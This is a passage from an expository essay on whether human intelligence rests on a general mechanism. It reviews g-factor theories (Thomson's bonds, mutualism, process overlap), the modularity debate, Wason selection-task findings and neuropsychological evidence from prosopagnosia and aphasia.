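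Psychologists don't agree on how many broad abilities there are. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* (2025) lists nine, with over 100 narrow abilities, and *Beyond Simple Averaging* (2026) lists 16. One reason is that a researcher needs at least three tests to identify each broad ability. Major calculates that ten abilities would take 30 tests, and most studies cover only four or five abilities. The list of broad abilities is a useful classification of what psychologists have tested, and it can grow when they test something else.

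### What g predicts

Scores on *g* predict how well people do at school, what occupations they reach and how well they perform at work. According to Burkart and colleagues, they also predict social mobility, health and survival, and *g* predicts such outcomes better than specific abilities do on their own. These are tendencies across large groups, and many individuals do much better or worse than their scores predict.

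Successful prediction is a good reason to think the tests measure something important, but it doesn't show that *g* is a cause. Gross domestic product (GDP) per head predicts a country's life expectancy quite well, but GDP is only a total of what farms, factories and hospitals produce, and it doesn't make any of them productive. Kovacs and Conway (2019) similarly treat IQ as an index of many specific abilities, not a reflection of one underlying general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls the statistical regularity "psychometric *g*" and the supposed cause "psychological *g*". Someone can accept psychometric *g* and use it to select pilots while doubting that psychological *g* exists.

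### Thomson's bonds

The obvious explanation of the positive manifold is that one quantity makes people better or worse at everything. Spearman later suggested that this quantity was mental energy, and more recent candidates include the speed of information processing. But in 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected that a general factor could arise without any general cause.

Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small processes, which Thomson called *bonds*. Their strengths vary from person to person, and being strong in one bond says nothing about being strong in another. A vocabulary test draws at random on 400 of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths. A jigsaw test draws at random on another 400. On average, 40% of the bonds in the first test, or 160, will also be in the second. If all the bonds vary equally, the expected correlation is the number of shared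 bonds divided by the number each test uses:

r = 160 / 400 = 0.4.

More generally, if each test draws on a proportion *p* of the bonds, the expected correlation between two tests is *p*. Four such tests would have the same expected correlations as those in the earlier example, and their first component would explain the same 55% of the variance, even though no single process is involved in all four.

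The near-perfect agreement between different sets of tests does not help decide between Spearman and Thomson. Ten tests that each use a random 40% of the bonds will together miss only about 0.6% of them (0.6¹⁰). Two long sets of tests will therefore measure nearly the same thing, the overall strength of a person's bonds, and their *g* factors will agree however the tests differ.

Thomson's theory has other problems. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that a narrow test should use few bonds and so have a low loading on *g*, yet some narrow tests have high loadings. For example, in *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests. All 55 correlations were positive, and tests of word knowledge as simple as pronunciation had especially high loadings. Jensen and Eysenck also noted that repeating digits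 forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem likely to share most of their bonds. Brain damage also sometimes removes a single ability, whereas damage to widely shared bonds should impair many at once.

### Mutualism

The mutualism model avoids some of these problems because abilities influence one another while they develop and don't have to share any parts. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that help each other grow. Their equation for the growth of one ability is

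dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ_{j≠i} Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, such as vocabulary, and the left side is how fast it is growing. The first term on the right describes growth without help from other abilities. This growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ, a limit that depends mainly on the person's biology. The constant aᵢ sets the pace. The second term adds the help from all the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. For example, a better memory makes it easier to learn words.

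Growth stops when the two terms cancel out, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The main simulation has 16 abilities, the limits average 3, and every M is 0.05. Someone whose limits are all exactly 3 reaches 12 on every ability, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. If that person's limit for memory were 4 instead, memory would reach about 13.1, and the other 15 abilities would also rise slightly, to about 12.2 each.

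Van der Maas and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 simulated people and drew every limit independently, so a person's limit for memory did not predict their limit for vocabulary. The final abilities still correlated at about 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted them well. With only four abilities and every M at about 0.136, the correlations would be 0.4, as in the earlier examples. When they made abilities in the same group help each other more than abilities in different groups, they got a pyramid like that of CHC theory. The positive manifold also remained when they made some of the influences slightly harmful.

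In this model, people can have the same *g* for different reasons. One might have started with an unusually good memory, another with a talent for language, and a third with no serious weakness.

### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway's *process overlap theory* is closer to Thomson's, but it has fewer processes, and some are used in more tests than others. Almost any difficult test requires *executive processes*, which direct attention, keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Other processes are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Burgoyne (2022) explains that all tests correlate because they all draw on the executive processes, and similar tests form clusters because only they share specific processes.

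*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that, under the theory, strength in one executive process can't make up for failure in another. By contrast, a good vocabulary can make up for poor grammar in a verbal problem, because both are specific to language. As a simplified example, suppose that a puzzle requires someone to keep the goal in mind, ignore a misleading clue and update an intermediate result. If the chance of managing each is 0.9, the chance of solving the puzzle is 0.9³, or 73%. If one of the three falls to 0.3, the chance of solving the puzzle falls to 24%, and even perfect performance on the other two would raise it only to 30%. A weak executive process can therefore limit performance on many different tests.

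Kovacs and Conway simulated test scores from this theory, without any single general ability, and found that a model with a general factor fits the scores. They conclude that being able to extract *g* from data doesn't imply that *g* causes anything.

Their theory still includes general mechanisms. An executive process that helps with verbal, numerical and spatial problems is domain-general by any ordinary definition. Even Thomson's bonds each serve many tests. People can therefore reject *g* as a cause without believing that the mind is a collection of separate modules, because a mind can have several general mechanisms without one general intelligence.

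### The case for a common cause

One reason to believe in a common cause is simplicity. A single quantity would explain hundreds of correlations, whereas the full mutualism model has a separate parameter M for every ordered pair of abilities, or 240 for 16 abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that many of these can be zero or equal, and that the parameters at least describe how the correlations arise, whereas they consider *g* "rather mysterious".

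Working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, is a plausible candidate for the cause. Its average correlation with *g* is 0.72, and in some studies that correct for measurement error the two are indistinguishable. But a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half the variance unexplained. Experimental evidence also suggests that executive attention matters more than storage. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people solved difficult pattern puzzles while doing a second task. They did worse when the second task occupied their executive attention, but not when it took up only verbal or visual storage. This fits process overlap theory well. A believer in a common cause could reply that executive attention is that cause, so the two sides would need to establish whether executive attention is one thing or several.

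Genetic evidence is harder for the rival theories to explain. Twin studies attribute between 50% and 80% of the variation in test scores and *g* to genetic differences, and some of the same genes affect different abilities. *STUDY ALERT* describes a study that estimated the genetic correlation between verbal and nonverbal ability from 1.7 million DNA markers in 2,500 unrelated twelve-year-olds. The estimate was 1.0, which would mean that the same genetic differences affected both abilities. But the standard error was 0.32, so the data are compatible with any correlation above about 0.4. Comparing twins in the same sample gave an estimate of 0.60.

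Mutualism can account for much of this. A gene that improves memory will indirectly improve vocabulary too, so it will show up in studies of both. The model also predicts that *g* will become more heritable as children grow up, which it does. Jensen's finding that the tests with the highest loadings on *g* tend to be the most heritable is harder to explain. To reproduce it, van der Maas and colleagues had to assume that the genetic influences on different limits are slightly correlated, with correlations between about 0.01 and 0.09. They acknowledge that this goes against the idea of the model. If the assumption is right, the correlations between tests come partly from a weak common cause and partly from abilities helping each other develop.

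Under the common-cause theory, *g* has a single source, but psychologists have not accepted any candidate for it. Researchers have proposed processing speed, brain size, the efficiency of neurons and several other quantities, all of which are related to *g*.

### Findings that could separate the accounts

More correlations between test scores are unlikely to settle whether a single general factor produces them. Van der Maas and colleagues show that their simplest mutualism model and a model with one general factor can imply exactly the same correlations. The two accounts make different predictions about development and the effects of interventions.

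The inventors of mutualism say the best refutation of it would be a measurable quantity that correlated perfectly with *g*. A strong *g* factor in babies would also count against it, since abilities that have hardly begun to develop haven't had time to strengthen one another. So far the evidence from infancy favors mutualism. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years and at age 18. But babies can't take vocabulary tests, so a proponent of *g* could argue that tests for infants measure something else.

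Mutualism also predicts that a child who improves in one ability will later improve in others. Ren and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2026, after testing 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times on associative learning and fluid intelligence. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) questioned this finding in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*. They couldn't get the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five statistical models. The model that Ren and colleagues had used suggested that better learning led to better reasoning later. But two models with the order of time reversed also showed positive effects, whereas a real effect should have changed sign. A fourth model showed no effect, and a fifth fitted the data well without any direct influence between the two abilities. Sorjonen and colleagues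 had earlier raised similar doubts about the best-known study supporting mutualism, from 2017. The most direct evidence for mutualism is therefore weak, though this doesn't show that the theory is false.

*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) also creates difficulties for a simple common cause. The researchers tested 425 Greek children and teenagers twice, about a year apart. Across the whole group, the average correlation between different families of ability was 0.541, but the average correlation between individuals' changes in those families over the year was only 0.147. Much of the first figure was due to age, since sixteen-year-olds do better than five-year-olds at nearly everything. After the researchers removed the effects of age and sex, the two figures fell to about 0.155 and 0.055.

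If children's abilities grew because one general resource was growing, a child who made unusual progress in reasoning should also have made unusual progress in memory. In one of Demetriou and colleagues' samples, that happened only slightly. In another, the children who improved across the board in one year weren't the same ones who did so in the next. This is little support for mutualism, which also predicts that progress will spread between abilities, though perhaps over more than a year. Some of the change scores were also unreliable, especially for working memory and spatial reasoning, and unreliable measurements make correlations look smaller. Demetriou and colleagues believe there is a core mechanism, but that its most active part shifts with age, from attention in early childhood to complex reasoning in adolescence.

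The most direct test would be to improve one ability and see whether others improve too. If *g* is a common cause, practising arithmetic should improve only arithmetic, unless the practice also changes *g*. If abilities help each other, some of the benefit should spread to other abilities, at least in children. Attempts to raise intelligence by training are therefore relevant to this argument as well as to adaptability, although van der Maas and colleagues warn that changing one variable in a complex system often has little effect.

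### Why g cannot measure breadth

All four accounts try to explain why some people do better than others, but none explains how many kinds of task people can do. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a division in psychology between the study of general mechanisms and the study of individual differences, which Lee Cronbach pointed out in 1957. *g* comes from the study of individual differences, so people who cite it as evidence that the human mind is versatile are using it to answer a question about general mechanisms.

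The correlation between two tests does not depend on the average level of ability. If everyone in the example with four tests improved by 20 points on each test, all the correlations would stay at 0.4. Something similar happened in Austria, where the scores of air force pilots and air traffic controllers rose on 11 of 12 subtests between 1992 and 2016. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) reports no change in how strongly the subtests correlated. But these people were highly selected, and in representative samples of Austrians the correlations have weakened over the past 20 years.

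The choice of tests is a bigger problem. Psychologists build intelligence tests from tasks that some people can do and others can't, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. They leave out tasks that nearly every adult can do, like recognising a friend's face or following a simple conversation, and tasks that nobody can do, like repeating 500 digits after hearing them once. But knowing how broad human abilities are requires knowing about both kinds of task. If people have the enormous blind spots that LeCun suspects, human test scores could not reveal them, because everyone would fail in the same way.

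The strength of *g* can fall as people become more capable. A group of school leavers might all know a little law and a little plumbing, with the keener ones knowing more of both. If half become lawyers and half become plumbers, then ten years later they will know far more overall, but the lawyers will do badly on a plumbing test and the plumbers on a law test, so the correlation between the two will probably have turned negative. Spearman noticed a milder case in 1904. Correlations between subjects were lower at Columbia University than in the preparatory school he studied, which he attributed to students concentrating on the subjects they needed.

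## Reasoning experiments and the case for mental modules

Correlations between test scores can't show whether a person uses the same mental process for different problems. Researchers can test this by keeping the form of a problem the same and changing its subject. People find a rule about letters and numbers much harder than a rule of the same form about borrowing a car, though the two should be about equally easy if people reason with a general mechanism. Since the 1980s, some evolutionary psychologists have used such results to argue that even reasoning depends on specialised modules.

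### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of modules in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025) lists his nine features. A module deals with one kind of information, works automatically and fast, and produces fairly simple outputs. Its intermediate steps are hidden from consciousness. It has its own brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. It is also *informationally encapsulated*, meaning it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. Fodor counted a system as a module if it had most of these features to an appreciable degree.

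Encapsulation mattered most to Fodor. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system can't use that knowledge. Encapsulation also helps explain some of the other features of modules. A system that uses little information can work quickly, and one that isn't affected by a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to.

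Fodor thought that the systems for perception and language were modules, but that the central systems, which decide what to believe and do, were not. As he described them, the central systems are about as general as a mechanism can be. He called them *isotropic* because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant to a belief. A juror considering an alibi, for example, may need to know about train timetables, tides or how long paint takes to dry. He also called them *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because he thought that how far someone should believe a hypothesis depends on how well it fits with all their other beliefs. An encapsulated system can't make either kind of judgement, because it can use only its own store of information.

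Even his claim about perception is disputable. When experimenters removed the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence went on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentioned an orange. The meaning of the whole sentence seems to have affected which word they heard.

### Massive modularity

Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers argued instead that planning, reasoning and decision-making also depend on modules, though not exactly of Fodor's kind. Their thesis is called *massive modularity*.

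Their main argument is that a general problem-solver would face too many possibilities, a problem called *combinatorial explosion*. Someone who can choose between ten actions at each of ten steps has 10¹⁰ possible plans, and considering one per second would take more than 300 years. A mechanism that evolved only for escaping predators could ignore nearly all of these plans. *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) adds that our ancestors' problems came from a few recurring families, such as finding food, finding mates and avoiding predators, so natural selection could fit a different method to each.

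A related argument is that natural selection can improve one part of a mind without damaging the others if the parts are separate. Carruthers argues that complex organisms have to be built from separate parts.

Neither argument shows that reasoning must be modular. A general reasoner could ignore most of what it knows, just as someone using a library can answer a question without reading every book. The philosopher Richard Samuels suggests that a few general devices could draw on a collection of specialised programs. Burkart and colleagues point out that built-in preferences can also narrow the search. For example, human infants prefer to look at faces, and many young animals attend to whatever their mothers are handling. A mind needs some such guidance, but the guidance can direct general learning instead of replacing it.

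The argument from evolution has similar gaps. Some traits can't change separately from others. Having two lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes as the symmetry of the rest of the body. Burkart and colleagues also report that new abilities seem to arise mostly by reusing existing brain tissue, not by adding self-contained units.

The case for massive modularity therefore needs experimental support. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) say they chose to study reasoning because most people consider it the clearest example of a general-purpose ability. They argue that an organism with a powerful general intelligence would not need a special mechanism for trading favours, so finding one in humans would imply that any general mechanisms are fairly weak. This doesn't follow, because a special mechanism can be useful even alongside a powerful general intelligence. For example, people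 can work out that a falling branch is dangerous, but they are still better off with a reflex that makes them duck.

### The four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the *selection task* in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing D, F, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

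The answer is D and 7. The rule is false if the D has any number other than 3 on its back, or if the 7 has a D on its back. The 3 doesn't matter, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 3. Most people choose the D, but many also choose the 3, and few choose the 7. In an early version with vowels and even numbers, only five of 128 students answered correctly, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*.

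People do much better with some other rules, such as one that allows only people over 19 to drink beer. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is too young. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined the results of 228 experiments. In the table, P is the "if" part of the rule (the D, or drinking beer) and Q is the "then" part (the 3, or being over 19). *Deontic* rules concern what people may or must do. The percentages leave out everyone who gave an answer other than these four, so they overstate success somewhat.

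| Cards chosen | Abstract rules | Everyday rules | Deontic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| P and Q | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| P, Q and not-Q | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| P and not-Q (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

Cosmides and colleagues think the improvement comes mainly from a mechanism for detecting cheats. Two people can both gain by exchanging favours, but someone who keeps doing favours for people who never return them will lose out. Natural selection should therefore have favoured people who noticed when somebody took a benefit without meeting its conditions. They report that 5% to 30% of people answer correctly when a rule merely describes something, compared with 65% to 80% when breaking the rule means cheating.

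Familiarity does not explain the difference. People still do badly with a familiar description such as "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice", but they do well with an unfamiliar bargain in which a person who gets a facial tattoo will receive cassava root. Cosmides and colleagues also cite good performance among the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, and evidence that children can detect cheats at age three or four.

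Experiments with *switched* rules can show whether people are looking for cheats or following formal logic. Suppose a car owner says, "If you borrow my car, you must fill the tank." A cheat has borrowed the car (P) and not filled the tank (not-Q), so looking for cheats gives the logically correct answer. Now suppose the owner says, "If you fill the tank, you may borrow my car." A cheat is still someone who borrowed the car without filling the tank, but those cards are now Q and not-P. People choose them even though they are the wrong answer in formal logic. Cosmides and colleagues conclude that a bargain leads people to use different rules of inference rather than making them more logical.

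That seems right, but the different rules needn't come from an evolved module. Anyone who has borrowed things will take the owner to mean that they can have the car *only* if they fill the tank. On that reading, borrowing it without filling the tank does break the rule.

### Rival explanations

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people have a general *schema* for permission. Whenever a rule says that someone must meet a condition before doing something, the schema directs attention to those who have done it and those who haven't met the condition. Cheating would then be only one of many kinds of violation that the schema helps people detect.

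Another explanation, a version of which Fodor defended, is that the two tasks differ in their logic. People given a rule about letters and numbers are testing whether it is true. People given the drinking-age rule accept it and look for violations, since a sixteen-year-old drinking beer breaks the rule without making it false. If this is the important difference, people should find it easy to check any deontic rule, meaning a rule about what people may or must do.

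Cosmides and colleagues tested these explanations by changing small details of deontic rules. In one experiment, the rule was that tribal elders required people to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around their ankle when they did a certain activity. When the activity was going out at night, which students like to do, 80% answered correctly, compared with 52% when it was staying at home and 44% when it was taking out the rubbish. Another experiment used the rules of a department store. When a manager had to approve expensive sales, 72% answered correctly, compared with 48% when the manager had to sign blue inventory forms and 32% when the rule was about where to file the forms.

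A third experiment kept the rule the same. Pupils assigned to an excellent school had to live in the town that paid for it. Four volunteers had processed the pupils' documents. When the volunteers were mothers who might have cheated for their own children, 68% of participants answered correctly. This fell to 45% when the volunteers were angry people trying to cause trouble, and to 27% when they were absent-minded old ladies who might have made mistakes.

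A schema that covers all permissions can't easily explain these differences. The groups were small, though, with 25 people for each rule in the first two experiments and about 33 for each story in the third. The drop from 72% to 48% is a difference of only six people. People also did better on the rules about staying at home and taking out the rubbish than they usually do on descriptive rules. Deontic rules in general probably make the task easier, and the possibility of cheating makes it easier still.

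Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) propose an explanation for both effects in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*. They suggest that people work out what a rule implies, starting with whatever comes to mind most easily, stop when an implication seems relevant enough, and then choose the cards that would test that implication. A story about mothers fixing school places immediately brings to mind one case, a child who has a place but lives elsewhere, whereas a story about muddled old ladies could suggest several kinds of mistake. If this is right, people's choices depend mostly on how they understand the story, and the task reveals little about reasoning.

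Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, tested this idea by giving the same people both descriptive and deontic tasks. They found that the same rule could produce mostly right or mostly wrong choices in either kind of task. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby had replied in 2000 that specialised mechanisms act before general comprehension does, so a possible cheat seems relevant because a module has picked it out. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, rejected this reply. Sperber himself believes in massive modularity, but he objects to using the selection task as evidence for it.

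The dispute has not produced an agreed theory. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories and called that number "embarrassing for cognitive science". They found that only two could predict how often people choose each combination of cards. According to the one that fitted the data better, which dates from 1970, people differ in how fully they realise they should look for cases that would prove the rule false.

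### General intelligence and the detection of cheats

If a separate module detects cheats, general intelligence might make little difference to how well people detect them. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011), in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, gave 70 card problems to 112 pupils at a selective college in Cambridge, England. Some problems involved exchanges, some precautions against danger, and some arbitrary rules, such as one requiring diet soda to be in a purple container. As a group, the pupils did better on exchanges and precautions than on arbitrary rules, even though all three kinds of problem had rules about what people had to do.

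Pupils with higher *g* scores did better on all three kinds of problem. The correlations were 0.25 for arbitrary rules, 0.36 for precautions and 0.44 for exchanges. Kaufman and colleagues attribute the low correlation for arbitrary rules mainly to less reliable measurement. Scores on exchanges and precautions had a correlation of 0.63, or 0.90 after correcting for measurement error. If different mechanisms handle the two, as Cosmides and colleagues think, those mechanisms probably share some parts or depend on the same general abilities.

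*Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys, 2013) reports evidence on the other side. In one experiment, 281 Belgian students each solved one card problem, some while remembering a pattern of four dots. Remembering the dots made students worse at testing a description but had no detectable effect on finding cheats. In a smaller experiment, scores on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers correlated with success at testing a description (0.38) but not clearly with success at finding cheats (0.16). The difference between those correlations could easily be due to chance, so the dot experiment is better evidence.

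The two studies may be compatible. Van Lier and colleagues showed the dots only after the students had read the story, so that the extra task wouldn't interfere with reading. The pupils in Kaufman and colleagues' study had 20 seconds to read each story and four seconds to judge each card. General ability may help people understand a situation quickly, and spotting the cheat may then take little effort.

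However, something that takes little effort needn't be innate. Experienced readers can't help reading a word they see, but people didn't evolve to read. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that AI systems trained on text, which have no evolutionary history of trading favours, also do better on the selection task when the rule is about some subjects than others. This suggests learning can produce such effects, although these systems learned from human writing and may have picked up the effects of human modules.

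### What counts as a module

Fodor himself rejected massive modularity. He argued that if every mechanism handles only one kind of problem, something has to send each problem to the right mechanism. Before a module for exchanges can detect cheats, something must identify "fill the tank if you borrow the car" as an exchange. Whatever does this has to examine every kind of input, so it can't be specialised.

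The psychologist H. Clark Barrett replied that no dispatcher is necessary. Enzymes in a cell float among thousands of molecules and act only on those that fit them. Modules could likewise share a workspace and each respond only to information of the right form. This would solve Fodor's problem, but the workspace would be open to information about every subject, so one part of the mind would still be general.

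Critics also complain that massive modularity is plausible only because its supporters have weakened the definition of "module". Carruthers dropped encapsulation, speed and several of Fodor's other features, and later dropped the requirement that a module deal with only one kind of subject. In *Modularity in cognition* (2006), Barrett and Robert Kurzban argue that modules should be defined by *functional specialisation*, meaning that each has a particular job. By that standard, a short-term store is a module because its job is to hold information briefly, but it is also a general mechanism because that information can be about prices, dishes or directions. A mind made entirely of such modules could therefore have many general mechanisms.

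In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2021), Pietraszewski and Wertz think the two sides have been talking past each other. They distinguish three levels at which we can describe a mind. At the *intentional* level there is a person who sees, believes and decides. At the *functional* level there are only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and at the *implementational* level there are cells and chemicals. Descriptions at different levels don't compete. For example, a patient may complain of back pain, and a doctor may explain it as a false signal in a system for reporting injury, caused by pressure on a nerve.

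According to Pietraszewski and Wertz, Fodor was working at the intentional level, where a module is something outside the control of a central self. If everything were a module in that sense, nobody would be in charge, which sounds absurd. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no central self to begin with, only many mechanisms that together produce the self. It seems obvious to them that the mind consists of parts with different jobs. Pietraszewski and Wertz recommend giving up the word "module".

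This explains why each side finds the other ridiculous, but it doesn't fully resolve the disagreement. In *Making sense of the modularity debate* (2024), Jonathan Egeland replies that most supporters of massive modularity also claim that mental mechanisms are specialised for particular subjects as well as particular jobs. How many subjects each mechanism serves is a question about the mind itself, and different answers imply different amounts of generality.

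### Modules that people build by learning

Burkart and colleagues distinguish modules by their origin. *Primary modules* are evolved adaptations that develop similarly in every member of a species. Young cats, for instance, tend to stalk and pounce on small moving objects. *Secondary modules* are skills that an individual learns with effort and practises until they become automatic. A pupil who first solves algebraic equations step by step may later do so almost without thinking. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not.

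A thoroughly learned skill can be as fast and effortless as an evolved one, so speed and ease can't show whether a module evolved or was learned. Burkart and colleagues suggest looking at variation instead, because primary modules, which evolved, should be much the same throughout a species, whereas secondary modules depend on what each individual has learned.

Researchers have found the ability to detect cheats in very different cultures, so it looks primary by this test. But exchange also occurs in every documented culture, so children everywhere get plenty of practice with it. By age three, for example, a child has often argued about whose turn it is. The ability could therefore be widespread because everyone has the opportunity to learn it, even if no one inherits it.

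### Why many modules can still give great breadth

Results from the selection task are good evidence that people don't apply one set of logical rules equally well to every subject. They don't rule out general mechanisms. Cosmides and colleagues accept that the mind contains some general-purpose tools, and Kaufman and colleagues think such tools work alongside modules on the same problems.

Many modules together can also handle a wide range of problems. Cosmides and Tooby compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife with many blades. Cosmides and colleagues even argue that human intelligence is powerful *because* it includes so many specialised systems.

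Adaptability depends more on where modules come from. A mind with only primary modules could handle a wide range of problems its ancestors faced but might struggle with anything much different, which is close to LeCun's view of people. If it can also build secondary modules, it can learn algebra, chess or reading. Each of these skills may be narrow, but the process that produces them has to work on many subjects, so it is a good candidate for a general mechanism.

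Modules can also work together. If each task needed three modules, a mind with 30 of them would have 4,060 possible combinations. But something would have to bring together information about different subjects, as when a builder estimates how long a wall will take and whether the customer is likely to pay. Carruthers suggests that language does this, because a single sentence can mention walls, weeks and debts. If he is right, even a massively modular mind has at least one general mechanism.

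## Brain damage and brain imaging

If language is what combines information from different modules, as Carruthers suggests, people who lose their language should also lose much of their ability to reason. Researchers can test this by studying people who have lost most of their language to strokes. They can test other proposed mechanisms in the same way. Damage to a general mechanism should make someone worse at many unrelated tasks, while damage to a specialised one should remove only one ability.

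### Double dissociations

A single patient rarely shows whether two abilities rely on separate mechanisms. If someone can still add after a stroke but can't do long division, the stroke may have damaged a mechanism for division, or it may just have weakened a general ability that both tasks need, since long division is harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A.

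*Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* describes 30 patients with damage to a bundle of nerve fibres that connects language areas on the left side of the brain. One patient named 95% of pictures correctly but could repeat only 60% of words. Another named only 28% of the pictures but repeated every word. If one task were simply harder than the other, both patients should have done worse on it, so at least two abilities can be impaired separately. Yet across all 30 patients, scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.73. Scores can evidently correlate strongly even when the abilities behind them can fail separately.

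But two separate faults can also come from a single module. Suppose one system gives every face a familiarity score. Acquaintances score 2 on average and strangers score 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a healthy person greets anyone who scores above 1. That person will be right about 84% of acquaintances and 84% of strangers. If brain damage lowers the threshold to 0, the patient will greet 98% of acquaintances but also half of all strangers. If it raises the threshold to 2, the patient will correctly ignore 98% of strangers but also walk past half of all acquaintances. These patients' results would show a double dissociation between recognising acquaintances and noticing strangers, even though both patients have the same system and differ only in its threshold.

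*Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can also appear in simulated neural networks with no clearly separable parts. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* discusses the complaint that the double-dissociation method assumes modularity from the start. So although a double dissociation is good evidence against a single ability that varies only in strength, it is not enough on its own to establish a module.

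### Faces and objects

The best-known candidate for a specialised mechanism is the one for recognising faces. People with *prosopagnosia* have great difficulty recognising faces, sometimes even those they know well. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* (Jansari, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes a man who acquired the condition but is still excellent at recognising objects. He can identify famous faces from their external features, so he hasn't forgotten who people are. He also identifies upside-down faces as quickly and accurately as anyone else. He seems to have lost the ability to take in how the features of an upright face fit together.

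Busigny and Rossion (2010), in *Acquired Prosopagnosia Is Not due to a General Impairment in Fine-Grained Recognition*, reject the explanation that people with prosopagnosia struggle with faces just because faces share the same basic layout and are therefore harder to tell apart than a cup and a shoe. Neuropsychologists have also described the reverse case, a man known as C.K. who could recognise faces but not everyday objects.

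Results are less consistent for people who have had prosopagnosia since early life. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* (Gerlach, Klargaard and Starrfelt, 2016) found no clear dissociation between face and object recognition in any of the ten people tested, and those who were worst with faces also tended to be worse with objects. But *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition* (Gerlach and Starrfelt, 2024) used the same tests with 21 other people with the condition and found that, as a group, they recognised objects within the normal range. *Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia* (Fry, Wilmer and colleagues, 2020) also found normal object recognition, using unfamiliar objects so that experience with things like cars couldn't affect the scores. The samples are small,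 but the more recent evidence favours a mechanism that serves faces much more than other objects.

Fodor would not have minded, since his disagreement with the supporters of massive modularity was about reasoning, not perception.

### Reasoning without language

People understand and produce language with a set of connected areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, called the *language network*. Researchers study it with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reports that the network responds whether people are listening, reading, speaking or writing. It responds most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to made-up words. It doesn't respond to mathematics or other demanding tasks that involve no language.

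Logic is a harder case, because philosophers have long suspected that people reason in sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested this in two ways. They first scanned healthy adults solving problems. In one task, people saw that 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7 and had to work out what would happen to 8, 4, 2 (it becomes 2, 4, 8, 4, 2). In another, they judged arguments such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So, the block is not large." The researchers compared these arguments with easier ones that used similar sentences, so any difference in brain activity should have come from the logic and not the reading. The language network showed little or no extra response to the harder logic.

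They then tested two people, S.A. and G.S., with severe *aphasia*, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Neither did better than chance at understanding sentences, but both could work out rules for lists of numbers, and they solved 25 and 26 of 30 pattern puzzles. Other people with severe aphasia can do arithmetic, plan, find their way around and understand what someone else believes. The McGovern Institute at MIT adds that people with aphasia can still enjoy chess and sudoku.

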